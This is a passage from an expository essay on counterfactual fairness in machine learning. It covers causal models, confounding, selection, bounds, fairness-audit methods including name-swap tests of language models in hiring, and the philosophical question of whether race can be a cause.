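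Rosenblatt and Witter know that parity does not guarantee counterfactual fairness once someone has specified a causal model. They consider a setting in which we have only a predictor and may build a causal model of our choice. Their theorem is true in that setting, but it doesn't help an applicant who wants to know what would have happened to her, because the answer doesn't depend on which model we choose.

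Parity implies counterfactual fairness under special assumptions. If *S* = 60 − 10*A* + *U* holds with the same *U* for every value of *A*, and the predictor must be a linear function of *A* and *S*, then only *S* + 10*A*, or a multiple of it plus a constant, satisfies parity. That score depends only on *U*, so it is counterfactually fair. Silva stresses that this result depends on the causal assumption. It would no longer hold if each value of *A* had a separate *U*, and that change is "undetectable by experiment".

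Rosenblatt and Witter also compared six predictors on the law school survey. Three were their versions of the levels that Kusner and colleagues proposed. Their Level 1 predictor used every variable except race and sex, which Silva rightly says is fairness through unawareness. Two others were simple corrections that adjust an ordinary prediction so that each student has the same relative position in the whole population as in her own group, one using means and standard deviations and the other using ranks. The last predictor used every variable. Rosenblatt and Witter tested whether predictions differed among the four groups defined by race and sex, with a small p-value being strong evidence of a difference.

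| Predictor | p-value | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Everything except race and sex | 1 × 10⁻⁴⁷ | 0.933 |
| Level 2, estimated knowledge | 0.951 | 0.936 |
| Level 3, error terms | 6 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.908 |
| Correction by mean and deviation | 0.983 | 0.919 |
| Correction by rank | 0.998 | 0.921 |
| Every variable | 3 × 10⁻¹⁷⁹ | 0.881 |

The simple corrections came closest to parity and were more accurate than Level 2 but less accurate than Level 3. This makes them good methods for achieving parity, but it can't show that they are counterfactually fair, because the test compares groups and doesn't measure what would have happened to any individual had their protected attribute been different.

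The Level 3 result is more informative because it provides evidence against a counterfactual model. A Level 3 model with independent background variables implies that the exam error terms should not differ among the four groups, but they did, with a p-value of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸.

Rosenblatt and Witter plotted 40 Black male students from the survey and were surprised by how sharply their order changed between predictors that satisfy parity. Silva replies that the methods use different information about students whose grades are hard to predict, so their rankings should disagree. He repeated the exercise with the students' true grades and an ordinary regression, and those rankings disagreed too.

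As a remedy, Rosenblatt and Witter propose that a fair predictor should keep the order of people within each group. They reason that someone who does better than another member of her group under unfair conditions should also do better without those conditions. In our example, this means assuming that *r* is 1. That may be reasonable, but it is a counterfactual assumption and doesn't follow from parity alone.

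Silva is right about the logic, since neither criterion implies the other in general. But Rosenblatt and Witter have a practical point. When a developer uses a model with independent background variables and has no good reason to trust its equations, parity is the only part of the result that anyone can check.

### Confounding and selection

So far, we have assumed that *A* is independent of the potential scores. This assumption is called ignorability, and a randomized trial guarantees it. Under ignorability, we can learn from the data how the group with *A* = 1 would have scored with *A* = 0, because its scores would have had the same distribution as the other group's. But we can't learn how each individual in the group would have scored.

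A hidden common cause, or confounder, removes even that. In the version with the poor region, applicants with *A* = 1 have an average *U* of −2, so they score 48 on average and the gap between the groups is 12 points. An analyst who didn't know about the region would attribute all 12 points to *A* and give our applicant a counterfactual score of 74 instead of 72.

Selection into the data can do the same even without a confounder. Suppose *U* is −10, 0 or 10, each equally common in both groups. People with *A* = 0 then score 50, 60 or 70, and people with *A* = 1 score 40, 50 or 60. If only those who score at least 55 apply, the applicants with *A* = 0 have scores of 60 and 70, while every applicant with *A* = 1 has a score of 60 and a *U* of 10. The average gap among applicants is 5 points, although having *A* = 1 rather than *A* = 0 lowers each person's score by 10. A model fitted to the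 applicants that assumes *U* is independent of *A* would put the average counterfactual score of those with *A* = 1 at 65, but each of them would have scored 70 with *A* = 0.

Silva's reply to the disability example also assumes that we have the right equations, and data on applicants don't supply them.

Fawkes and colleagues show that, if ignorability holds in the general population, a model with independent background variables can remain valid after selection exactly when two ratios are equal for everyone. The first is a person's chance of entering the data divided by the rate at which her own group enters. The second is the chance she would have had with the other value of the attribute, divided by the other group's rate. In the last example, an applicant with *A* = 0 and a score of 60 was certain to apply, and two thirds of her group did, so the first ratio is 1.5. With *A* = 1 she would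 have scored 50 and not applied, so the second is 0.

The condition can be used to rule such models out. Adult, a widely used data set on incomes, contains 48,842 records from a 1994 US census database. It includes everyone in the census who met certain criteria, such as working a positive number of hours and earning more than 100 dollars a year. Women entered it at a little under half the rate of men. A woman who met the criteria was certain to be included, so for the two results to be equal, her chance of inclusion as a man would have to be about 2.1. No probability can exceed 1, so no model with independent background variables can give the right counterfactuals for sex in this data set, provided that sex is random in the population as a whole. Nabi and Shpitser tested their path-specific method on the same data, and Fawkes and colleagues point out that the conditions for identifying the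 effects the method measures do not hold there.

Passing the test proves little. Fawkes and colleagues say that users of such a model should argue that the data cover the whole population, that selection was random, or that selection happened to balance in the required way. They don't make the assumption for race even in the general population, because a child's race is correlated with her parents' education, wealth and where they live.

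The data don't show who would have applied whatever their attribute, because we only see whether each person applied with the attribute she has. This is a problem for any attempt to save the model by restricting the question to those people.

Silva agrees that selection is a serious problem and thinks the paper could have gone further. His main objection concerns closure, the idea that the causes of a protected attribute must be protected too. He also considers it irrelevant that most published graphs assume ignorability, because those papers kept their examples simple to introduce new concepts. But a developer who gives up ignorability still has to specify how the background variables depend on *A*, which the applicants' records don't show.

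### Several models at once

One response is to look for predictors that are nearly fair under several rival models, as Russell, Kusner and colleagues do in *When Worlds Collide* (2017). Requiring exact fairness under all of them is usually too strict, because each model adds constraints, and eventually only a predictor that gives everyone the same value can satisfy them all.

They therefore require only that the prediction change by at most ε when the attribute changes, with a probability of at least 1 − δ. Their algorithm minimizes the prediction error plus a penalty that grows whenever the change under any of the models exceeds ε. They increase the penalty's weight until the requirement holds for 95 percent of people under every model.

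Suppose we think *r* could be either 1 or −1. Our applicant's score, *S* + 10*A*, is 72. With *A* = 0, she would still get 72 if *r* is 1, but 48 if *r* is −1. To keep the change within 6 points in either case, we could move everyone's score three quarters of the way to 60. Her score would then be 63, and her counterfactual score would be 63 if *r* is 1 or 57 if *r* is −1. This protects against using the wrong model, but it also reduces all differences between applicants to a quarter of their former size.

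Russell and colleagues found the same trade-off on real data. For the law school survey, they combined the additive model with the hidden-knowledge model, and the prediction error rose as they lowered ε. For the COMPAS data from Broward County, they used two models with different arrows. Even with a small δ, their classifiers were clearly more accurate than a constant prediction and approached the accuracy of an unconstrained classifier as ε increased. The loosest setting, δ = 0.5, gives only a weak guarantee, since the prediction may change by more than ε half the time.

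"When Worlds Collide" rejects averaging the fair predictors from the different candidate models, because the average could be unfair under every one of them. Its method protects people if the true model is among the candidates. A reviewer for NIPS, where the paper was published, asked where the candidates would come from, since people who don't know the true model seldom have a set of fully specified models to choose from.

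### How much hidden confounding would it take?

*The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* (2019) starts from one model and examines how unfair its predictor could become if hidden common causes exist. It keeps the model's graph but allows the background variables to be correlated, then finds the worst-case violation of counterfactual fairness for a chosen amount of correlation. It uses a fast procedure for confounding between two variables and a numerical search for more than two.

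Confounding can make a predictor counterfactually unfair. Suppose *A* lowers a student's school grade by 10 points, and each grade point adds half a point to her test score. A fair predictor could use the part of the test score that the grade does not explain. But if a hidden factor raises both the grade and the test score, a regression might estimate that each grade point adds 0.8 points, and the predictor would then subtract too much for the grade. Changing *A* from 1 to 0 would raise the grade by 10 points and the test score by 5, but the predictor would subtract another 8, so the student's prediction would fall by 3 points.

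Even under strong confounding, predictors designed to be counterfactually fair lost less fairness than ordinary ones, including those that just leave out the protected attribute. This is a good reason to prefer them when we trust the graph and the form of the equations. But the analysis doesn't measure how much confounding there is. A college can learn from it that its predictor would stay acceptably fair up to a correlation of, say, 0.2, but it needs other evidence to argue that the actual correlation is lower.

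### When the graph is unknown

*Learning for Counterfactual Fairness from Observational Data* (Ma, Zhang and Guo, 2023) shows how an error in the causal graph can make a supposedly fair predictor unfair. In its example, the task is to predict salary. Race affects education, education affects salary, and salary affects what kind of car a person buys. If the analyst reverses the last arrow, so that the car appears to affect salary, the car is no longer a descendant of race in the graph. A predictor built on every non-descendant of race will then use the car, which brings back the effect of race.

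Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph*, avoid guessing the direction of arrows that the data do not determine. They sort the variables by whether they descend from *A* in all, only some, or none of the graphs that remain possible. Their strict predictor uses only variables that descend from *A* in none of these graphs, while a relaxed version adds those that descend from it in only some.

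The strict and relaxed versions were tested on simulated data from 100 random graphs of each size. With ten variables, changing the attribute changed an ordinary model's predictions by 0.288 on average and the relaxed version's by 0.023. The strict version's predictions did not change, but its error was 1.137, compared with 0.621 for the ordinary model.

They also prove that the doubtful category disappears if nothing in the graph causes *A*, so we can then find all of *A*'s descendants as reliably as if we knew the whole graph. In a data set of 395 students, with sex as the attribute, sex had four descendants in the learned graph: study time, going out, weekday drinking and weekend drinking. Leaving them out raised the error only from 3.49 to 3.51.

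The strict method uses only variables that *A* does not affect. These variables keep their values whatever *r* is, so the method needs no structural equations and avoids the problem of individual counterfactuals. But the admissions model has no such variables. Zuo and colleagues also assume no hidden common causes and no selection, because the learning algorithms may fail otherwise.

Ma and colleagues try to do without a given causal model. Their system learns to generate a counterfactual record for each person and trains a predictor to treat the real and generated records alike. They assume that nothing causes the protected attribute and that the relation between the outcome and its direct causes is the same in every group. They accept that exact counterfactual fairness is impossible in principle without a causal model. The generated records are guesses about individuals, so the system still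 contains an implicit choice of *r*.

An auditor may want to know how much the verdict depends on the graph. Ten variables allow about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ possible graphs, so nobody can check them all. The method in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* resamples the data many times, learns a graph from each sample, and lists every graph that fits equally well. It then fits equations to each graph and reports the range of results.

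In a simulation with three variables, the audit's result depended heavily on the auditor's background knowledge. Without any, changing *A* from 0 to 1 switched an average of 21 percent of a logistic regression's negative predictions to positive, with a range from 0 to 60 percent. When the auditor specified that *A* comes before the other two variables, the average rose to 58 percent, with a range from 50 to 67. When the auditor instead ruled out an arrow from *A* to one of them, the average fell to 0.4 percent, with a range from 0 to 7. Both restrictions narrowed the range, which made the audit look more certain, but they led to opposite conclusions.

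### Bounds

Rho and colleagues accept that the data allow many answers and try to calculate their range. For example, if we still assume that the two test scores are jointly normal, our applicant's expected score with *A* = 0 is between 48 and 72. It would be above a cutoff of 45 whatever *r* is, but the data don't determine whether it would be above a cutoff of 70. Silva considers bounds of this kind worth pursuing.

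Their method works with variables that have a limited number of values. It builds on Balke and Pearl's idea that Bob had to be one of four types, according to how he would respond to Ann. Rho and colleagues show that a limited number of types is always enough. For example, four yes-or-no variables need at most 17 types for each background variable. The algorithm repeatedly draws a possible set of types and responses that fits the data, calculates the counterfactual quantity each time, and reports the interval that contains 95 percent of the results. In a simulation with 50,000 records, the intervals for the direct, indirect and spurious effects all contained the true values.

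They then applied it to COMPAS scores, counting a score above 5 as high. For a woman charged with a misdemeanor who had at most two prior offenses, the probability of a high score would have been between 8 and 47 percentage points higher if she had been a man. For a woman with a similar record but a felony charge, the interval ran from 6 points lower to 31 points higher. The first interval shows the direction of the effect but leaves its size uncertain, and the second includes zero, so it doesn't show even the direction.

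More data can't narrow down *r*, so the 95 percent interval depends partly on how often the algorithm tries each value of *r*. If we drew *r* evenly between −1 and 1, the interval for our applicant's expected score would run from 48.6 to 71.4. It would exclude 72, the correct answer if the admissions model is true. Rho and colleagues note that an auditor can report the full range instead, which is safer when the extreme case is plausible.

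Bounds also depend on the graph. Rho and colleagues found that the COMPAS score was counterfactually fair with respect to race, because their graph had no causal path from race to the score. African-Americans were 23 to 28 percentage points more likely to receive a high score, but under this graph the association was entirely spurious. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* used data from the same county to audit three classifiers that predicted reoffending without using race as an input. Among white defendants whom the classifiers predicted would not reoffend, between 27 and 42 percent would have been predicted to reoffend if they had been African-American. For one classifier, both ends of the reported range were 28.8 percent.

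The two audits examined different predictors, but they reached different conclusions about race mainly because they made different assumptions about hidden causes. Rho and colleagues allowed for a hidden common cause wherever their learning algorithm left one possible. The other audit assumed there were no hidden causes and placed race before a defendant's criminal record, so it counted the association between the two as an effect of race.

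## What do fairness audits compute when they change an attribute?

Both audits of the Broward County data stated their causal assumptions. Many fairness audits make no such assumptions explicit. They produce a second version of a person's record, with a different race or sex, and check whether the system's output changes. Researchers use the word "counterfactual" for several procedures of this kind, and these can give different answers about the same person. Our applicant has *A* = 1, a test score of 62 and a decision score of 59, and four of the procedures would treat her as follows:

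| Procedure | What stays fixed | How the record changes | Her new decision score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute flip | Every other input, including her test score | The auditor sets the recorded *A* to 0 | 62 |
| Fitted causal model | Her background variables | The auditor sets *A* to 0 and recalculates its descendants | 72 |
| Transport between groups | Her rank within her own group | She gets the test score at the same rank among people with *A* = 0 | 72 |
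| Model-written record | Whatever the language model leaves alone | A language model rewrites the record | Depends on what it writes |

### The attribute flip

An attribute flip changes only the recorded protected attribute in a system's input. For our applicant, the flip gives a gap of 3 points, the office's deduction, while the full counterfactual gives 13. An auditor can use the flip to answer the question in *Carson*, with the score held fixed. This requires no causal model, only running the system twice. If the output changes, the system is using the recorded attribute.

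An unchanged output is much less informative. If the office ranked applicants by test score alone, an auditor would have no attribute to flip and the office would pass, even though that ranking is not counterfactually fair. Any system that never receives the attribute passes in the same way, however much the attribute affects its output indirectly. A flip can replace the full counterfactual when *A* affects none of the system's other inputs, which is rarely true of race or sex.

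A different complaint is that flipped records are unrealistic. De Lara, González-Sanz and colleagues (2021), in *Transport-based Counterfactual Models*, point out that changing only the sex on a typical man's record can produce a record of a woman who is 190 cm tall and weighs 85 kg. A system trained on real people may behave oddly on records unlike any it has seen. But a flip can mislead even when the new record is ordinary. Many people with *A* = 0 score 62 on the test, but our applicant would not have scored 62 if *A* had been 0.

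Ceragioli and Primiero (2025), in *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)*, propose changing the attribute and running the classifier again without the features that the attribute affects. In their loan example, they change a man's marital status from married to divorced and drop his income and work experience, which marital status can influence. The classifier gives him a 60 percent chance of a loan both before and after, so it passes the check. This avoids guessing what he would have earned, but the second prediction uses less information than the first. In the admissions model, we would have to drop the test score, and the best guess for an unknown applicant with *A* = 0 is 60. Our applicant's actual score is 59, so the check would give a gap of 1 point, which is neither the office's deduction nor the full effect of *A*.

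### Counting switched decisions

When a system makes yes-or-no decisions, auditors can report the positive switch rate, which is the share of rejections that become acceptances when the attribute changes, and the negative switch rate, which is the share of acceptances that become rejections.

Suppose the office admits everyone with a decision score of at least 60, and ten applicants with *A* = 1 have test scores of 38, 42, 47, 52, 54, 57, 59, 62, 65 and 70. After the 3-point deduction, only the applicants with 65 and 70 get in. A flip removes the deduction, so the applicant with 62 gets in as well, and 1 of the 8 rejections switches. The full counterfactual also adds 10 points to every test score, so everyone who scored 52 or more gets in, and 5 of the 8 rejections switch. The negative switch rate is zero in both cases because nobody loses a place.

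If the office ranks by test score alone, it admits three of the ten. The positive switch rates are then:

| Office's rule | Attribute flip | Full counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Test score minus 3 points | 1 of 8 (12.5%) | 5 of 8 (62.5%) |
| Test score alone | 0 of 7 (0%) | 4 of 7 (57%) |

A switch rate therefore means little unless the auditor reports how she changed the record. The rate also depends on the cutoff. With a cutoff of 85, nobody's decision would switch under either procedure, even though the full counterfactual raises every decision score under the first rule by 13 points.

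The same contrast appears in real data. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* audited three classifiers on the Broward County records. Flipping race would have changed none of their decisions, which shows only that race was not an input. Under linear causal models fitted to the data, however, between 28 and 39 percent of the African-American defendants predicted to reoffend would have had the opposite prediction if they had been white. These percentages depend on the causal models.

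### Averaging the two predictions

Some methods use the flip to correct a system as well as to test it. Arévalo and Oliva (2026), in *CAFP*, run a trained classifier *f* twice on each person's features *x*, once with each value of the attribute, and average the results:

*f̂*(*x*) = ½ [*f*(*x*, 0) + *f*(*x*, 1)]

They call a predictor counterfactually fair if *f*(*x*, *a*) = *f*(*x*, *a*′), that is, if it passes every flip test. They present this as an approximation and say that their use of "counterfactual" is "purely operational" and not based on a causal model.

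The method would give our applicant a score of (62 + 59)/2 = 60.5, and flipping her recorded *A* would no longer change it. But if *A* had been 0, her test score would have been 72 and her averaged score (72 + 69)/2 = 70.5. Averaging removes the 3-point direct effect but not the 10-point indirect effect.

Arévalo and Oliva tested the method on three data sets with three kinds of classifier. For logistic regression on the Adult income data, the gap between men and women in favorable predictions fell from 18.7 to 11.6 percentage points, while accuracy fell only from 84.6 to 84.3 percent. On COMPAS data, the gap by race fell from 23.6 to 16.3 points. With a random forest on the Adult data, the gap fell only from 19.3 to 18.4 points. The averaged prediction depends only on the other features, so any remaining gap must come from differences in those features. The method guarantees demographic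 parity when the features are independent of the attribute, but Arévalo and Oliva acknowledge that this isn't true of any of their data sets.

They also state a bound that they say companies could use to certify a system. It concerns equalized odds, which requires people with the same true outcome to have the same chance of a favorable prediction in both groups. Under the bound, the difference that remains after averaging is at most half the average change that a flip causes. This can't be right in general. If an office ranks by test score alone, a flip changes nothing, so the bound is zero. But among applicants who would go on to graduate, perhaps 70 percent of those with *A* = 0 and 40 percent of those with *A* = 1 reach the cutoff. That difference of 30 points would make a certificate based on the bound false.

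The claim that this method approximates counterfactual fairness is based only on flipping the recorded attribute. Arévalo and Oliva can claim only that the averaged score doesn't depend on the recorded attribute, which is useful when a company has to use someone else's system and can't retrain it.

### Matching people across groups

Optimal transport replaces the causal model with a matching between two groups. It pairs records across the groups, using all of both distributions and making the average squared distance between paired records as small as possible. De Lara and colleagues treat the record paired with a person's record as that person's counterfactual.

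With a single score, matching applicants by rank gives the smallest total distance. With the normally distributed scores used earlier, our applicant's match scores 72, the same answer as in the admissions model. De Lara and colleagues prove that the two approaches agree for some classes of causal model, including linear additive ones.

With transport, we can avoid having to assume whether background factors add to the score or multiply it. If they multiply it, scores are more spread out in the group with the higher mean. Matching ranks then gives our applicant 74.4, as the multiplicative model did, without our having to specify the equation.

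But transport doesn't avoid the problem of individual counterfactuals. Matching ranks requires assuming that a person would have kept her rank in the other group, or equivalently that *r* = 1. It also attributes the whole difference between the groups to *A*, which is the mistake of the analyst who didn't know about the poor region. Without further assumptions, the method only justifies comparing a person with whoever holds the same rank in the other group.

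Matching records with several variables is also difficult because the closest match depends on each variable's units. *Sequential Conditional Transport on Probabilistic Graphs for Interpretable Counterfactual Fairness* (2024) addresses the lack of causal structure by starting from a known graph and transporting one variable at a time. Each change then has a simple interpretation in terms of ranks, but the method again requires knowing the graph.

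Auditors also choose how much of a person to hold fixed. Generali Lince and colleagues, who match predictions by rank among students of equal ability, hold only ability fixed in the counterfactual and redraw the remaining influences. If a distracting neighbor spoiled a student's homework, she may have a quieter neighbor in the counterfactual. Their method therefore compares distributions of predictions, and can't show what a particular student's prediction would have been with the same bad luck.

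Another approach pairs each person with a real member of the other group. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2025) matches each loan applicant to the person in the other group who has the same recorded outcome and the most similar financial features, such as income and credit score. It then compares how much each feature contributes to the two predictions, since a lender might approve both people but rely on credit score for one and employment history for the other. Popoola and Sheppard don't claim that the match is a causal counterfactual, and it usually isn't. The matched record is realistic because it belongs to a real person, but matching hides the indirect effect, as did the earlier comparison of applicants with the same test score.

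### Records written by a language model

In *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026) used an 8-billion-parameter language model to determine what else would change if a person's race were different. They gave the model the person's record and asked what the record would have looked like in that case. They instructed the model to change only features with a plausible causal path from race and to avoid stereotypes.

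They did this for two data sets, one on urinary tract infections in young children and the other from COMPAS. They discarded any rewritten record that conflicted with a causal graph learned from the data, which left 271 of 398 pairs for the infection data and 2,853 of 3,696 for COMPAS. For comparison, they made pairs by flipping race alone.

Anderson and colleagues used the pairs to correct TabPFN, a neural network that makes predictions from tables. They used activation steering, which adds a vector to the network's internal activations while it runs, without retraining it. The vector was the difference between the network's activations for the original and altered records at a late layer. They measured unfairness as the average absolute difference between the two records' predicted probabilities, and tried each vector on both data sets. The table gives the change in this measure, so negative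 numbers are improvements.

| Pairs used to learn the vector | Infection data | COMPAS data |
|---|---|---|
| Infection, flipped | −0.154 | −0.089 |
| COMPAS, flipped | −0.125 | +0.165 |
| Infection, model-written | −0.021 | −0.018 |
| COMPAS, model-written | −0.088 | −0.046 |

The first vector also lowered accuracy by 5.5 percentage points on the infection data and 4.3 on COMPAS, while the vectors from model-written pairs lowered it by at most 2 points. Anderson and colleagues suggest that flips produce unrealistic records, so a vector learned from them captures more than race. This is plausible, but the two kinds of pairs also differed in number and filtering. They also suggest that the chosen layer contains a representation of race that different tasks share. The evidence for this is weak, since disabling the layer reduced the measured unfairness by only 1.6 percent.

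They also report that the improvement came mainly through the direct effect of race rather than through correlated features, but their calculation doesn't separate the two. Its mediator is the layer's activations, so "direct" means the part of the effect that bypasses the layer. That part could include an effect of race through a defendant's prior convictions.

The results from flipped pairs show only that the network became less sensitive to recorded race, while those from model-written pairs could show more if the language model rewrote the records correctly. Given our applicant's record, the language model might raise her test score to 72 or to 65, or leave it at 62 if it treats a lower score for people with *A* = 1 as a stereotype. In that last case, the rewritten record would be a flip. We can't use the filter to determine which version is right, because the algorithm that learned its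 graph assumes that there are no hidden common causes. Anderson and colleagues therefore describe the filter as a practical proxy for causal consistency.

### Swapping names in prompts

Audits of language models usually change a name instead of a recorded attribute. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on pairs of candidate profiles for real entry-level jobs. The profiles in each pair were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. For each profile, the model answered yes or no to a phone screen. Each model judged 24,024 pairs.

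GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, returned "yes" 2.12 percentage points more often for White names than for Black names. None of the 13 later models significantly favored White names, and nine significantly favored Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points.

An average gap near zero can hide many individual differences. GPT-5.4-mini had no significant gap, yet it gave the two candidates different answers in 1,775 pairs. In 871 of these only the White name got a yes, and in 904 only the Black name did. About 78 percent of the model's answers were yes, so roughly one in six rejected candidates with a Black name would have been accepted with the White name, and about 5 percent of the accepted ones would have been rejected. We can't attribute all of these differences to race, because two White names might also have produced different answers.

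Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) included a control of this kind in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*. They sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, and asked for ratings, yes-or-no decisions and rankings of four candidates. In some rankings, all four names signaled the same race and sex, to show how much apparent bias arises by chance. None of their 36 planned comparisons between racial groups remained significant after correction for multiple testing. Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by about 0.11 places, which was about as large as any demographic effect on the rankings, or larger.

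Vohra and Ravikiran also found that changing only the names can be an uninformative test. The models always ranked the four applications equally when only the names differed, but they also did so when only a hobby differed. When asked the purpose of such a request, the models identified it as a test of fairness or bias 89 percent of the time. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore relied mainly on rankings in which the candidates' qualifications also varied. They conclude that an audit certifies only the interface and wording it tests.

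GPT-4o-mini's results illustrate their point. In the yes-or-no test by Gao and colleagues, it favored women by 1.85 percentage points. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked the same model to estimate salaries, and its estimates averaged $899 higher for the male version of a résumé. Across five models, each asked to play two job roles, estimates were between 0.98 and 2.82 percent higher for male versions.

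The two studies also changed different things. Keita and colleagues changed the name, title and pronouns, but also how the résumé described the candidate, with words such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. In a separate test on 300 résumés, they varied the descriptions independently of the name, title and pronouns. The descriptions affected the estimate in all eight combinations of model and role. The name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect in four, where they accounted for between about a third and three fifths of the gap.

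If people describe themselves differently because of their sex, changing the description moves the audit from a flip toward a full counterfactual. But the researchers chose the words to match stereotypes and did not estimate how any particular candidate would have written her résumé. They also kept work history, education and skills the same, so the audit can't detect an effect of sex that runs through them. *Beyond the Name* (2026) found that language models can recover ethnic background even from résumés without names or other identifying details, though this alone doesn't show that ethnic background affects the models' decisions.

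A name swap can show that a model responds to the name in that task. This is a narrower finding than a response to race, because names also suggest class and other things. A name swap also can't measure how race affected the qualifications on the résumé. To study that effect, Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, built 60,800 résumés from US population statistics, so that education and experience vary with race and sex as they do among real workers. They divide the indirect effect of race or sex on a model's score into a part that runs through education and experience, which an employer might defend as a business necessity, and a part that runs through name and address.

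Tests of eight models revealed five patterns of discrimination that overall gaps had concealed. For instance, a model could favor a group's names but score the same group lower because of its education and experience, and the two effects could cancel out. The estimates are averages over a population, so they don't show what any one applicant would have scored. Any difference in education between racial groups also counts as an effect of race unless the recorded confounders, such as age, explain it.

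## Can race or sex be a cause if it cannot be changed?

We calculated that our applicant would have had a decision score of 72 by replacing the equation for her protected attribute with *A* = 0. If *A* is race, nobody could make this change to a real person, and some statisticians therefore conclude that race is not a cause of anything. If they are right, the score of 72 is meaningless, however good the equations are. Discrimination law would also have a problem, because a person suffers direct racial discrimination only if her race caused her worse treatment, as Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues point out in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025).

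"Race cannot be changed" can mean four very different things. It can mean that nobody has the means to change it, just as nobody can move the moon, even though the moon could have been farther away. It can mean that the laws of nature forbid the change, as they forbid a spacecraft from overtaking a beam of light. It can mean that the result would be a different person, just as the number seven could not have been even, because any even number would be a different number. Or it can mean that nobody has said what the change would consist of. If a doctor asks how a patient would feel with a different lifestyle, the patient could live differently, but the question has no answer until the doctor says which habits she means.

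If we have no means of changing a cause, we are limited in what we can do about it. Counterfactual fairness has a more serious problem if Nora would not have been the same person had she been white, or if "white" does not describe any definite change.

### Holland's principle

In 1986 the statistician Paul Holland argued that something can be a cause only if it could, in principle, be a treatment in an experiment. His motto was "no causation without manipulation". He compared several explanations of why a woman did well on an exam. If her teacher coached her, we can ask how she would have done without the coaching, because the teacher could have withheld it. Her sex could not have been withheld in this way, so for Holland, saying she did well because she is a woman means only that women did better on the exam than men.

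For Holland, something can be a cause even if practical or ethical obstacles prevent anyone from running the experiment. He excluded race because he thought a person whose race changed would no longer be the same person for the purposes of the comparison. In 2003 he wrote that, as a white man, he found it "close to ridiculous" to ask what would have happened to him had he been Black.

In *Causation and Race*, Holland (2003) argues that race still matters in causal research because a treatment may affect racial groups differently. Suppose free coaching raises test scores by 8 points among applicants with *A* = 1 and by 3 points among the others. An experiment could establish this, and a college could use the result to narrow the gap in scores. But on Holland's view, the question of what our applicant would have scored with *A* = 0 has no answer.

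Holland's principle excludes some things that look like obvious causes. He denied that a child's achievement in primary school could be a cause of her choice of secondary school, because he found it hard to conceive of achievement as a treatment. Yet achievement helps determine which schools will admit her. In the admissions model, the test score would not be a cause of the decision score, even though the office uses the test score to calculate it. Holland could reply that the office responds to the recorded score, which a clerk could alter. But a clerk could also alter the recorded race, so by that reasoning recorded race would be a cause of the office's 3-point deduction.

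### The argument, premise by premise

Marcellesi (2013), in *Is race a cause?*, reconstructs the case against race as a cause in five steps:

1. Race is a necessary property of a person, meaning one that she could not have lacked.
2. A person of one race therefore could not have been of another.
3. No counterfactual that begins "if she had been of another race" can therefore be true, except trivially.
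4. Race therefore has no defined effect on any individual.
5. Every cause has a defined effect on individuals.

It follows that race is not a cause. The word "trivially" in step 3 reflects Lewis and Stalnaker's theory, in which a counterfactual with an impossible antecedent is true whatever its consequent. If Nora could not have been white, then "had she been white, the university would have accepted her" and "had she been white, the university would have rejected her" would both be true, and neither would be informative.

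Marcellesi rejects steps 5 and 1. Against step 5, Marcellesi argues that if, as Holland thought, achievement in primary school has no defined individual effect, then some genuine causes have no such effect. Also, some methods of causal research, such as Charles Ragin's qualitative comparative analysis, do not define causes by counterfactuals.

This may be enough to defend the claim that race is a cause, but not to defend counterfactual fairness. Counterfactual fairness compares two predictions for the same person, so it requires race to have a defined effect on her. If step 5 were the only mistake, race could be a cause and the definition of counterfactual fairness would still have no content.

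Step 1 therefore matters more. Holland's reason for it was that race could not be a treatment in an experiment. Marcellesi replies that something can be possible even if no experiment could bring it about. For instance, the universe might have contained slightly less matter, even though no experimenter could remove any. Marcellesi proposes the motto "No causation without counterfactual states" instead.

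Marcellesi also doubts that the experiment is impossible. Suppose a person's race depends on biological factors and on environmental ones, including social and cultural factors. Thirty days after conception, experimenters assign both at random, using genetic engineering for the biological factors and swapping embryos between mothers for the environmental ones. The experiment would be immoral and is far beyond present technology, but neither obstacle matters under Holland's principle. The experiment involves no contradiction and doesn't seem to break any law of nature.

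Marcellesi concedes that this experiment would not assign race if race depends on who a person's biological parents are. This exception is large because, according to *Which Effect of Race?* (Leavitt, 2026), nearly all accounts of race and ethnicity base membership on classifications that people justify by descent. Many philosophers, following Saul Kripke, believe that nobody could have had different biological parents. Together, these views support step 1 better than Holland's principle does, because if being white would have required different parents, Nora could not have been white.

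But descent determines a person's race only in combination with a rule for classifying people. One country might count anyone with a Black great-grandparent as Black, while a neighboring country goes by appearance. A light-skinned woman with one Black great-grandparent would be Black in the first country and white in the second. If her parents had crossed the border before she was born, she would have had the same ancestors and the same genes but a different race. Changing the race of someone whom every existing society would classify the same way would take a larger change in the rules, but she could still have the same parents. Step 1 is therefore true only if race depends on ancestry alone.

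The steps in between are less important. Step 2 defines "necessary", and step 4 applies step 3 to the definition of an effect. Some philosophers dispute step 3, because mathematicians seem to learn something when they work out what would follow from a false conjecture. The structural equations can't settle this dispute, because they give our applicant a score of 72 whether or not *A* = 0 is a possible state for her. Being able to calculate the score therefore doesn't show that the supposition makes sense.

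Marcellesi also argues directly that race can be a cause. In the example, a society's only employer pays members of group A 30 percent less than equally qualified members of group B because he believes that group A's work is worth less. The natural explanation for a group A worker's low wage is that she is an A and the employer has this belief, and it seems correct that she would have earned more as a B. Someone who denies that race is a cause needs another explanation, and usually says that the employer's perception of her race lowered her wage.

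### Interventions that nobody can carry out

In *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* (2018), Pearl describes "no causation without manipulation" as a mantra that became a dogma in some research communities and led to a "cultural prohibition" on calling sex or race a cause. Pearl and the philosopher James Woodward allow interventions that no human could perform. In *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026), Suk and Lyu side with Holland against this view, but they illustrate it with the moon's gravity, which causes the tides although nobody can adjust it.

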